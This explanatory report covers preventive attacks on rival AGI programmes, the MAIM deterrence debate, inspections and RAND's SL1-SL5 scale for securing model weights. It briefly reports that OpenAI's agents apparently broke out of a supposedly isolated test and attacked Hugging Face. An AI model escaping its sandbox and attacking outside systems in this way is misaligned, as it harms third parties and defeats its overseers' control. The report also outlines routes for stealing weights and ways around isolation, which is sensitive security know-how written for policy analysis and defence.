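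### How far the comparison with AGI goes

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI is more like nuclear technology than like electricity or the printing press, and they compare advanced chips with uranium. They also cite the American debate over China as evidence that governments may consider preventive attacks. But that debate did not lead to an attack, and an AGI programme differs from a bomb programme in several ways that matter to an attacker.

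Because software is easy to copy, sabotage is less effective against AI programmes than it was against nuclear ones, and espionage is more dangerous. A developer can restore a lost model from a backup, whereas the Germans had to replace the heavy water they lost at Vemork. A thief with enough chips could also run a stolen model at once, without the four years the Soviet Union needed to turn Fuchs's information into a bomb.

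Chips are scarce and concentrated in a few places, which helps the attacker. A country under export controls might need years to replace 100,000 of them. Chips are also harder to hide than uranium, because Iran's 440 kilograms of it would fit in a lorry, whereas a large data centre's power demand would reveal its location even if it were underground.

But chips also have commercial uses, so a government that lost one data centre could take over others, whereas Iraq had no other reactor like Osirak to take over. Replacement chips would probably be better than the old ones, too. If chips improve by 30 per cent a year, as Berg and Ho assumed, a programme that spent the same amount a year later would get 30 per cent more computing power than it had lost. The comparison with uranium therefore works best for a country that has few chips and can't buy more.

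It is unclear what would count as reaching AGI, so an attacker would struggle to choose when to attack or to find out whether an attack had worked. American scientists knew within days of China's first nuclear test what the bomb was made of. Reaching AGI might produce no comparable signal. This uncertainty should discourage a cautious government, but a frightened one might attack early because it could not tell when it would be too late.

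Progress in AI may also take months where nuclear programmes took years, which would make a short delay more valuable to an attacker. China tested its first bomb almost ten years after Mao Zedong approved the project, so a six-month delay would have lengthened the work by only about 5 per cent. If two countries were both within a year of AGI, the same delay could determine which built it first. Faster progress would also leave less time to gather intelligence and think. American officials studied China's programme for more than three years and still misunderstood it, and a government facing an AGI programme might have to decide whether to act within weeks.

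Governments ran the nuclear programmes, but private companies own most of the leading AI projects. Companies publish more about their work and usually have weaker protection than weapons laboratories, which helps an attacker. They may also be easier to discourage, because a company has to persuade its investors to spend more after an attack, whereas Saddam could order more spending after Osirak. But several companies in the same country may be pursuing AGI, so crippling one would not stop the rest.

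If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Israel's raid led Iraq to create the kind of weapons programme that the raid was meant to prevent. Bombing a private AI developer might likewise persuade the developer's government to take over the project.

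## Deterring a rival's programme by threatening to sabotage it

A government that fears a rival's AGI programme might not need to sabotage it if the threat alone persuaded the rival to hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built a theory of deterrence on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself.

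### How the threat would work

Under MAIM, a state that tries to get superintelligence alone has to expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The rivals would start with the mildest measures and go further only if the project continued. They would spy on it, then secretly degrade its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres, then bomb the data centres or their power supply. They could then threaten targets unrelated to AI. Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder, and each step gives the other side a chance to back down.

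A red line is the act that would trigger the response. The main candidate is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, and the successors then do the same. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, distinguishes this from today's use of AI to help human researchers.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the regime would need maintenance. They want states to explain their escalation ladders to one another in advance, discuss red lines, and learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services. New data centres would be built far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. Governments would also let each other see what the largest data centres were doing, and would avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals suspected them of preparing a bid for dominance.

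That last request would make no sense in nuclear deterrence, which works by retaliation. A nuclear state must hide or protect enough missiles to punish an attacker after a first strike. Under MAIM, the deterring state would strike before its rival has attacked anyone, and its threat works only while the rival's data centres stay exposed.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and think it answers several objections. In their view, MAIM needs neither a retaliatory force that can survive an attack nor reliable attribution, because a developer that expects sabotage has reason to be careful whoever carries it out. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That precedent is awkward for their argument because the 2025 strikes seem to have delayed the programme only slightly and left outsiders knowing less about it.

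The 2025 paper claims that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers, because they can sabotage one another's projects fairly easily. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that they expected it to become "the default regime". The evidence fits this prediction better, since Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to think in these terms yet. Covert sabotage could already be happening, but it could not deter anyone if the victim never noticed it.

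The prediction that MAIM will restrain a race requires five things to be true:

1. A rival would see a bid for superintelligence as a threat to its survival.
2. It could detect the bid in time.
3. It could stop the project, or delay it long enough to matter.
4. It could do so without setting off a war that it was unwilling to fight.
5. The leader, knowing all this, would hold back.

### Would a rival fear for its survival?

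Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might find a way to disarm a nuclear power. Other governments could not rely on that state's promises to use superintelligence peacefully. Even its allies would be in danger if it lost control of its AI.

Michael Mazarr, of RAND, doubts that any government will face such a moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others, and thinks many of its discoveries will take years to become weapons or goods. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. A disarming attack that missed a few dozen warheads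 would leave enough for a terrible retaliation. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, adds that a rival could stay close behind the leader by stealing its model.

The defenders reply that a recursion could turn a short lead into a very large one. Sam Altman has speculated about AI doing a decade of research in a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the earlier pace. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier companies plan for a recursion, and that governments cannot stake their security on the companies being wrong.

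Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. But a government may also fear a rival's programme too little. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. If Chinese leaders share this view, they have no reason to threaten a rival's programme, and they may realise too late that they were wrong.

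### Could it see the bid coming?

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but that progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and the efficient use of data, which leave few outward signs. The success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Arnold also counts at least a dozen American laboratories that a foreign intelligence service would have to watch, and thinks a breakthrough could happen faster than spies could report it. A state that expects sabotage also has good reason to spread false information that understates its progress.

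Arnold writes that American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project. Or they might overlook an important new model design and do nothing while China pulled ahead. Because the second mistake could be fatal, fear of it would push governments towards sabotaging harmless projects. Each side might also attack because it expected the other to, even if neither was close to superintelligence.

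Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They add that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the case for inspections is circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see, and without inspections it can't see what a rival's AI programme is doing. It would have to make some other threat to get its inspectors in, and the rival would resist that as blackmail.

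It is also hard to tell when a developer has crossed the red line. It can automate slightly more of its research every month, so a rival may never get as clear a reason to act as a missile launch would provide. Rendall and colleagues suggest that this automation may have begun, since AI coding agents already play a crucial part in building new systems.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague red lines can also deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. But Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold such as "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone.

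A vague red line works best when states can easily stay well away from it. No country needs to attack a foreign power grid to run its economy, but AI developers compete by automating their research, so they would press against any vague limit on automation. The MIRI essay proposes an earlier red line, on manufacturing advanced chips or concentrating compute in large data centres. This would be easier to monitor, but it would forbid much of what the United States and China are already doing, so a state would have to threaten force over activities that most people regard as ordinary business.

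### Could it stop the project?

Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks also have limits. The MIRI essay points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier copy. Their hardware also varies and belongs to several organisations, so engineers could probably contain an attack before it reached most of the machines, if only by turning off the power. In two tabletop exercises described in the essay, players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects. The projects slowed but never stopped. The results of such exercises depend heavily on what their designers assume about sabotage, so they are weak evidence.

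MAIM's defenders think a rival's programme is easier to sabotage than this. Hendrycks and Khoja write that frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware at sites too large and hot to bury easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take so much time and money that the leader might lose its lead. Delaney adds that a backdoor, real or merely claimed, could make the leader distrust its own model.

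The strikes of 2026 showed that an attacker can close a single data centre for more than six months. They did not show that anyone could close every frontier site in a large country, so a delay is much more plausible than a permanent halt. A six-month delay would let the attacker catch up if it was six months behind and could keep working. Otherwise it would have to attack again, without the advantage of surprise.

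### Could it avoid a war?

The United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Wildeford and Delaney think that this could deter China from sabotaging an American project, and that bombing the project would be even riskier. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Most governments currently regard training a model as legitimate and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous.

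Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change with circumstances and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. An attacker could also begin with small covert operations and negotiate before anyone fired a missile.

However, the example of vague deterrence that MAIM's proponents give also weakens their case. If American nuclear threats keep foreign hackers away from the power grid, the United States could extend the same threats to its data centres. Sabotaging them, as MAIM requires, would then be as dangerous to the saboteur as attacking the grid.

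Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr warned in RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that each side would study the other's progress with near-paranoia, which could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say that such critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself.

A frightened government might attack a rival's programme even without a doctrine for doing so. But armed forces that adopted mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as doctrine would write attack plans and hide implants in foreign networks, while officials left their own data centres exposed. In a crisis, both sides would then have an attack they could launch quickly and a strong reason to strike first.

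### Would the leader hold back?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that a credible threat of sabotage would be enough to deter a state. A state that gives up its programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the programme were sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope the programme survives.

Suppose success would be worth 100 to the leader, the project costs 10, and sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. The leader still gains 10 on average by going ahead (0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10). If it also expected to lose a further 20 whenever it was stopped, the average result would fall to −6 (10 − 0.8 × 20 = −6), and it would do better to abandon the project.

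Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which threatens a rival with failure, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens it with additional harm. The MIRI essay concludes that sabotage probably cannot stop a determined state from building superintelligence, so MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to escalate. But the essay allows that cautious leaders might refuse a gamble that looked favourable on average. Mazarr also sees a temptation to build superintelligence before the attack comes and then use it to prevent the attack.

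Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would continue at all costs, and they answer that MAIM can be useful even if the leader does. Growing interference would show the leader how seriously its rivals took the matter and steer it towards methods that alarmed them less. The leader would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it protected everything and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know its intentions. These would be real benefits, but deterrence would still have failed if the project continued under attack.

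Delaney reduces the argument to three premises. He puts a 70 per cent chance on China expecting the United States to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance on China then acting strongly enough to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance on the United States then backing down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three hold. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but any argument that depends on this many premises is fragile. If each of the five premises above had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

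### A simple model of the decision to attack

A rival that weighed its options coldly would attack if the expected gain exceeded the expected cost:

*chance of success × value of stopping the programme > cost of the operation + chance of war × harm from war*

Suppose the chance of success is 0.6, the value of stopping the programme is 100, the operation costs 5, the chance of war is 0.3 and the harm from war is 150. These numbers and their units are arbitrary. The expected gain is 60 and the expected cost is 50, so the rival attacks. The table changes one or two values at a time.

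| Change | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 5 + 0.3 × 150 = 50 | Yes |
| Dispersal cuts the chance of success to 0.4 | 40 | 50 | No |
| Reassurance cuts the value of stopping the programme to 80 | 48 | 50 | No |
| Threats of retaliation raise the chance of war to 0.4 | 60 | 65 | No |
| Dispersal cuts success to 0.4, but fear raises the value of stopping to 150 | 60 | 50 | Yes |

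A programme can prevent an attack by making it harder, less worthwhile or more dangerous for the attacker. But threats of retaliation make war more likely if the rival attacks anyway. Dispersal may protect a programme only for a while, because the rival's fear is likely to grow as the programme approaches superintelligence.

Building defences could provoke the attack they are meant to prevent. If a rival learns that its chance of success will fall from 0.6 to 0.4 when the new sites open next year, it gains 10 by attacking now but would lose 10 by attacking later. This is the best argument for the MAIM proposal that states leave their data centres exposed, though a state could also reduce the danger by dispersing early, before rivals see its programme as a threat.

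How a project is protected also affects how a rival would attack it. Suppose the rival could also launch a missile strike, at the same cost of 5, with a 0.9 chance of success and a 0.55 chance of war. The strike would have an expected gain of 90 and an expected cost of 87.5. Its margin of 2.5 is smaller than the margin of 10 for covert sabotage, so the rival would prefer covert sabotage. If better computer security then cut covert sabotage's chance of success to 0.4, only the missile strike would still be worthwhile. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns of this outcome, arguing that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and would be dangerously unstable.

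The model can include false alarms by assuming that the rival is unsure whether the programme is close to superintelligence. Attacking a harmless programme brings the same losses as a justified attack but no gain. With the original values, an attack is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 83 per cent sure (50 ÷ 60). If the rival values stopping the programme at 300, because it thinks its survival is at stake, the expected gain from a justified attack rises from 60 to 180 and it needs to be only 28 per cent sure (50 ÷ 180). If it attacked whenever its estimate was 30 per cent, and its estimates were accurate, seven out of ten attacks would hit harmless programmes.

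Frightening talk about superintelligence can therefore be dangerous even if accurate, because it lowers the standard of evidence a rival needs to attack. Dispersal raises that standard by making an attack less likely to succeed. If the chance of success were 0.4, the same frightened rival would need to be 42 per cent sure before attacking.

Real leaders don't calculate like this, and the model leaves out their option of waiting for better information. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine the decision using more variables. They consider two motives for war over AGI, to secure its advantages and to deny them to a rival, whereas the simple model covers only the second.

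### What models of the race add

RAND published a mathematical model of the race to AGI in which each country weighs the advantage of getting there first against the risks of rushing. The result can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Both could slow down if their governments concluded that the risks outweigh the advantage of being first.

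*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why fear of disaster might not slow a race as it slows a nuclear attack. In its nuclear comparison, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than V, where

*V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π*

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, I is the cost of the strike and D is the destruction if the strike fails. With π at 0.5, I at 10 and D at 100, the prize must exceed 120 to justify a strike. If D doubles to 200, the prize must exceed 220. If π falls to 0.1 with D at 100, it must exceed 1,000. A state is therefore more cautious when failure would be more destructive or when the enemy's missiles are better protected.

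In the paper's model of an AGI race, the corresponding threshold does not depend on D. A player who waits does not reduce the risk of catastrophe, because the other player can still cause one and there is no credible second strike to make that player wait too. MAIM is meant to provide this missing restraint. If sabotage were certain and effective, players would face a penalty for racing that they could avoid by waiting, but the objections to the five premises are reasons to doubt that sabotage would be certain and effective.

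*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) is more hopeful. It uses another mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Such an agreement would need a way to detect cheating.

### Inspections and mutual transparency

Governments could inspect each other's training activity instead of relying on spies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest tracking the location of advanced chips, watching data centres with cameras that reveal tampering, and sending in inspectors. They also suggest that an AI system could examine a developer's code and tell the other side only whether the developer was complying.

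Hendrycks and Khoja regard such measures as the mature form of MAIM. They expect governments to adopt inspections only under pressure, and think the threat of sabotage would both provide that pressure and enforce the agreement. Arnold objects that the AI tools for inspection do not exist yet and may arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds. Delaney recommends developing verification methods whatever one thinks of MAIM, because any agreement to slow AI development would need them.

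Inspectors would have to see the models that developers have not released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that agree to limit their pace but can see each other's new capabilities only after deployment. The longer the delay between development and deployment, the larger the lead a company can build in secret before its competitor responds, and the more attractive it is to break the agreement. A government deciding whether to trust a foreign programme would face the same problem as these companies. By this reasoning, an agreement that let inspectors see only products on sale would be weak, and giving them early access to internal models would make it much stronger.

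### Promises not to attack, and resilience

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", starts with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. He would add better intelligence, continued investment so that the United States does not fall far behind, and above all resilience. Resilience includes dispersing, hiding and defending AI sites, and preparing society for accidents and attacks.

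*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for resilience. Its model is the Cold War, when each superpower's ability to ride out a first strike reduced the other's reason to launch one. An AI industry that could survive sabotage would likewise be a less tempting target.

This is nearly the opposite of MAIM. Mazarr wants both sides to feel safe because neither can cripple the other, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja want the threat of being crippled to make both hold back. In the simple model, resilience lowers the chance that sabotage succeeds, but it does not make the programme less frightening to a rival. A data centre that nobody can destroy could go on to produce superintelligence, while invulnerable retaliatory missiles are useful mainly after an attack. Mazarr's approach therefore depends on his view that progress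 will be gradual and uneven. If a sudden recursion is possible, a well-protected programme could use that protection to attempt one.

A government could also break a promise not to attack with few consequences, especially if it did so in secret. A public promise would still have some value, because the government would find sabotage harder to justify to its allies. The promise would be more reassuring if the government also promised not to attempt a recursion.

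### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The different names leave it unclear whether the two sides mean to discuss superintelligence or AI in general. They set a November deadline for their next exchange.

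An incident channel could prevent some of the mistakes Arnold fears. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese laboratory, American officials could use it to explain what had happened and offer evidence. But they could not do so until the developer knew its agents were responsible, and the Chinese government might not believe them.

The dialogue gives the two governments a place to discuss red lines and escalation ladders, which both MAIM's defenders and critics such as Wildeford and Delaney regard as important. But it does not let either government check what the other is training, and a channel for incidents does not commit either government to refrain from sabotage or to admit to it.

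### Hiding from spies while reassuring rivals

A programme that wants to reassure its rivals has to show them roughly how much compute it has, what it is training and how much of its research is fully automated. The same information would help thieves and saboteurs choose their targets. An inspector who can examine training software might also learn the methods that give the leading programme its advantage.

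Delaney's recommendations show that the two aims conflict directly. He suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race build data centres in remote places and not pursue SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale for protecting model weights, so that rivals can see in and use cyberattacks instead of bombs. For those who prefer the race, he suggests hardening and dispersing data centres and threatening severe retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also think protecting weights from the most capable states is less important than protecting them from terrorists and insiders.

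However, weak security is a poor way to reassure anyone. A developer that left its network open to Chinese intelligence would also leave it open to criminals and other governments. The spies might misunderstand what they found, or suspect that the developer had planted it. The developer might also move its most sensitive work elsewhere, so that the rival would see only its least important work.

Deliberate disclosure would be safer. A programme could strictly protect its weights and methods while letting inspectors measure its total compute or confirm that people still directed its research. It could start before dispersing or hardening its sites, so that rivals had less reason to fear it by the time it became harder to attack. But inspectors can check only the sites they know about, and a government that suspected a hidden site would keep spying.

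## Securing a programme against state attackers

An intelligence service can use hacking, bribery, bugging or burglary to get to a programme's model weights, and closing one of these routes does not close the others. The usual measure of how well a developer has closed them all is the five-level scale, SL1 to SL5, that Sella Nevo and colleagues introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024).

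### How RAND built the scale

Nevo and colleagues interviewed just over 30 people, including security staff at frontier companies, government officials and specialists in insider threats. They sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, then listed 38 methods of stealing model weights. They included a method if there was evidence of its use, if several experts reported non-public cases, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge.

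Twelve of the 38 routes are ordinary hacking, such as stealing passwords or exploiting software flaws. Seven need physical access, which can range from planting a device to a military takeover. Five rely on people, through bribery, extortion or a spy who applies for a job. Another five are specific to AI, including distillation. Three go through suppliers, three use eavesdropping or similar methods, and three avoid the main defences, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights.

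The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each route was for each group of attackers against an average technology company. If a group scored above 1 on a route, the security level designed to stop that group had to include a defence against that route. Eight routes were feasible only for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them.

The scores are a rough consensus, not measurements. The experts mostly agreed about weak attackers but disagreed about the strongest. Some thought SL3 would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Security officials told RAND that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public, so the public evidence probably understates what states can do.

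| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Main additions | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Tracking every copy of the weights; outside reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, through software that makes copying hard | Two |
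| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; encryption while the model runs | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; extreme limits on people and suppliers | Eight |

Each security level includes everything in the levels below it. The layers of defence have to be independent because a state may already know a secret way through several of them. If an attacker had a 50 per cent chance of getting past each independent layer, it would get past four in about 6 per cent of attempts (0.5⁴) and past eight in about 0.4 per cent (0.5⁸). But if one administrator could switch off all eight, an attacker who recruited that person would in effect face a single layer.

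RAND defines security levels SL1 to SL4 by whether a system can "likely" thwart the attackers each level covers. For SL5, it requires only a plausible claim that the system can do so. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the government's security agencies.

### What SL5 would require

The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn this top level into something a company could build. The non-profit effort was founded in March 2025 at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. One of its leaders said it had around 40 people in *Security* (2025), a talk given that May. By March 2026 it had about 100 on its technical side alone, including security engineers from frontier companies. It had also published a first draft of its standard, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security*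 (2026). OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed, though that doesn't mean they endorse every requirement.

The draft covers the measures that take years to prepare. It considers an attack in which about 1,000 experts spend several years and up to $1 billion. The draft is mainly useful for protecting a laboratory that has almost automated its own research.

**Isolated networks.** All work on the protected models takes place on a network with no outside connection. Within it, the machines that can read the weights are kept in smaller isolated areas called "weight enclaves". A hacker in another country has no direct path to the model and needs an insider, a supplier or physical access. This makes an attack harder but not impossible, since Stuxnet reached an isolated network at Natanz.

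A hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave should prevent theft of a model's weights, even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the thief, because the weights are so large. If the weights took up two terabytes and the limit were 100 kilobytes a second, copying them out would take about 230 days.

The cap is much harder to keep when a programme uses its model heavily. A million copies of a model, each writing ten tokens a second at four bytes a token, would produce 40 megabytes a second. A cap that let all that text out would also let out the whole file in about 14 hours. Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest processing the output inside the enclave and sending out only what people need. If 1 per cent of the text left, stealing the file would take 58 days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps, which some thought extremely useful and cheap and others thought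 ineffective and very disruptive.

Only tested and digitally signed software runs in an enclave, and nobody can write code there interactively. This should stop malicious programs written by intruders, employees or AI agents. AI agents run experiments in confined machines elsewhere on the isolated network.

**Hardware checks.** Each AI chip has to prove its identity and show that it is running approved software before it receives any data. It also has to encrypt what it sends to other chips and prevent its server from reading its memory. An attacker who controlled the server, perhaps through a compromised management chip, still could not read the weights. Current chips do not fully meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protection depends on a separate processor, and chip makers' security claims generally exclude physical attacks. Developers have to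 ask for better protection before the manufacturer finalises the design.

The protected areas follow American standards for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence. They have shielding to stop outsiders reading the signals that electronic equipment gives off, and double doors to stop one person slipping in behind another. They contain no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Employees fall into five tiers, and only the top tier may enter without an escort. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and two must approve any important operation on the weights, so bribing one employee should not be enough to compromise them.

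### What protection from sabotage adds

RAND designed its scale to prevent theft. Nevo and colleagues explicitly left out attacks that corrupt a model or make it unavailable, and they did not include data poisoning in their 38 attack routes. A programme could therefore meet every requirement of SL5 and still lose months to a bomb or a corrupted training run. Thiergart and colleagues include sabotage in their aims, but their draft covers corruption in much more detail than bombs.

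Some measures help against both theft and sabotage. Signed code makes it harder to slip in a flaw, and two-person approval would have hindered a lone intern like the one ByteDance accused. Other anti-theft measures could make sabotage worse. RAND's SL5 rules out any backup method of recovering encryption keys, so thieves can't exploit one. But a saboteur who destroyed the keys would then make the weights useless even to their owner. A programme worried about both threats could divide a recovery key among several guarded sites, though this would weaken secrecy somewhat.

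Checks on data are the least developed part. Under the draft standard, everything from outside stays in a separate holding area until software has screened it, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker. Until screening improves, a programme can at least keep old checkpoints and a record of where each dataset came from.

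Requiring trusted parts is easier than verifying that parts can be trusted. The draft requires developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. If someone had altered 100 chips in a shipment of 100,000, a random sample of 500 would include at least one altered chip only about 39 per cent of the time. Reaching 95 per cent would take a sample of 3,000. Even then, the test has to detect the alteration. Buying from several suppliers limits the damage when testing fails, but the most advanced chips may have only one supplier.

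Spare equipment looks like good value. If a one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion and its equipment stays useful for five years, standing idle for six months wastes about $5 billion. A $100 million stock of transformers and cooling parts that prevented such a closure would pay for itself if the chance of needing it was above 2 per cent. The stock has to be kept away from the site, or the same strike may destroy it.

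Dispersal conflicts with protection against theft. Under the draft standard, each enclave must stay in one facility and cannot connect to another over a network. Large transfers must be carried on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and they list this among their open questions. A programme that wanted both dispersal and protection against theft could train a separate model at each site and carry backups between sites.

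Companies cannot provide their own air defence. American law lets some federal agencies and, since December 2025, trained state and local police disable hostile drones, but data centre owners have no such power. A government that wanted its AI industry to survive a war would have to decide which private sites its armed forces should defend, and an enemy would learn from that choice which sites the government valued most.

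### Where the developers stand

No frontier developer is publicly known to have reached SL5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of it, and developers will probably automate AI research before they achieve it. Thiergart and colleagues aim to reach SL5 in 2028 or 2029. They want companies to prepare early enough that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding they need it.

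The companies' own documents are consistent with this. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4, including a limit on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to the weights. The controls were meant to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but Anthropic explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind's framework of that year recommended roughly SL4 on RAND's scale for a future model that could fully automate AI research. This recommendation does not show how secure Google's existing systems are.

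Such documents describe the controls a company has chosen, but seldom how those controls performed against a capable attacker. Incidents are more informative, although they concern particular systems. According to RAND, at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by early 2024. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 after the company shared it with outside researchers, and an employee of a Mistral customer leaked a Mistral model the following January.

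OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. After the July attack on Hugging Face, the company took a week to realise that its own agents were probably responsible. They had broken out of a supposedly isolated test. A network built to the SL5 draft would have no outside connection for agents to exploit. In September OpenAI's staff did well to find the recorder in a conference room, but whoever put it there had already recorded something.

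Outsiders have no agreed standard for judging any of this. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that drew on 21 experts, found no security standard specific to AI data centres and called for a phased one that starts with current best practice. The programme for a July workshop held by NIST (2026), the American standards agency, lists several attempts to fill the gap, including the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI. RAND was still presenting a standard for SL3, which suggests that the industry is far from SL5.

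### Slower research or a safer lead

Isolation slows everyday work. Researchers have to carry data between buildings, do without outside software and wait for others to test their code. A company also cannot sell access over the internet to a model kept on an isolated network, even if it is the company's best. Companies in a race fear that careful developers will lose to careless ones. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would harm productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that only a few dozen people should have access to the model's weights, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable.

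People who favour strict security reply that a lead is worth little if a rival can copy the work behind it. Suppose a programme needs 24 months to finish a model, is 12 months ahead, and would lose its whole lead in a theft. Controls that slowed its work by 10 per cent would delay the model by 2.4 months. They would be worthwhile if they cut the chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points (2.4 ÷ 12). A theft of weights alone would usually erase only part of the lead, so the threshold is probably higher.

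The case for strict security grows stronger as AI does more of the research. A laboratory that gets most of its value from running a model internally loses less by disconnecting it from outside networks, and the model becomes a more valuable target. This favours light controls on today's commercial models and strict controls on the first systems able to automate research, provided the developer can identify those systems in time.

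RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for a secure data centre that runs finished models. According to the paper, engineers could build one now with proven technology, including devices that let data flow in only one direction. Because its software is fixed and its connections are very limited, it would suit national security work and emergencies but not a laboratory that changes its code every day.

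### Vetting and foreign staff

Some American security specialists would keep citizens of rival states away from the most sensitive work. Their best argument is that a foreign government can coerce an employee who has no wish to spy by threatening family at home. Chinese law also obliges citizens to support intelligence work. In addition, American investigators have trouble checking an applicant's past in China.

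Excluding researchers from China would do a programme great harm. MacroPolo, an American think tank, counted the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 and found that 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States. Many of them would probably go to work for competitors if they were excluded. In 1950 the United States took away the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California. It let him leave for China five years later, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

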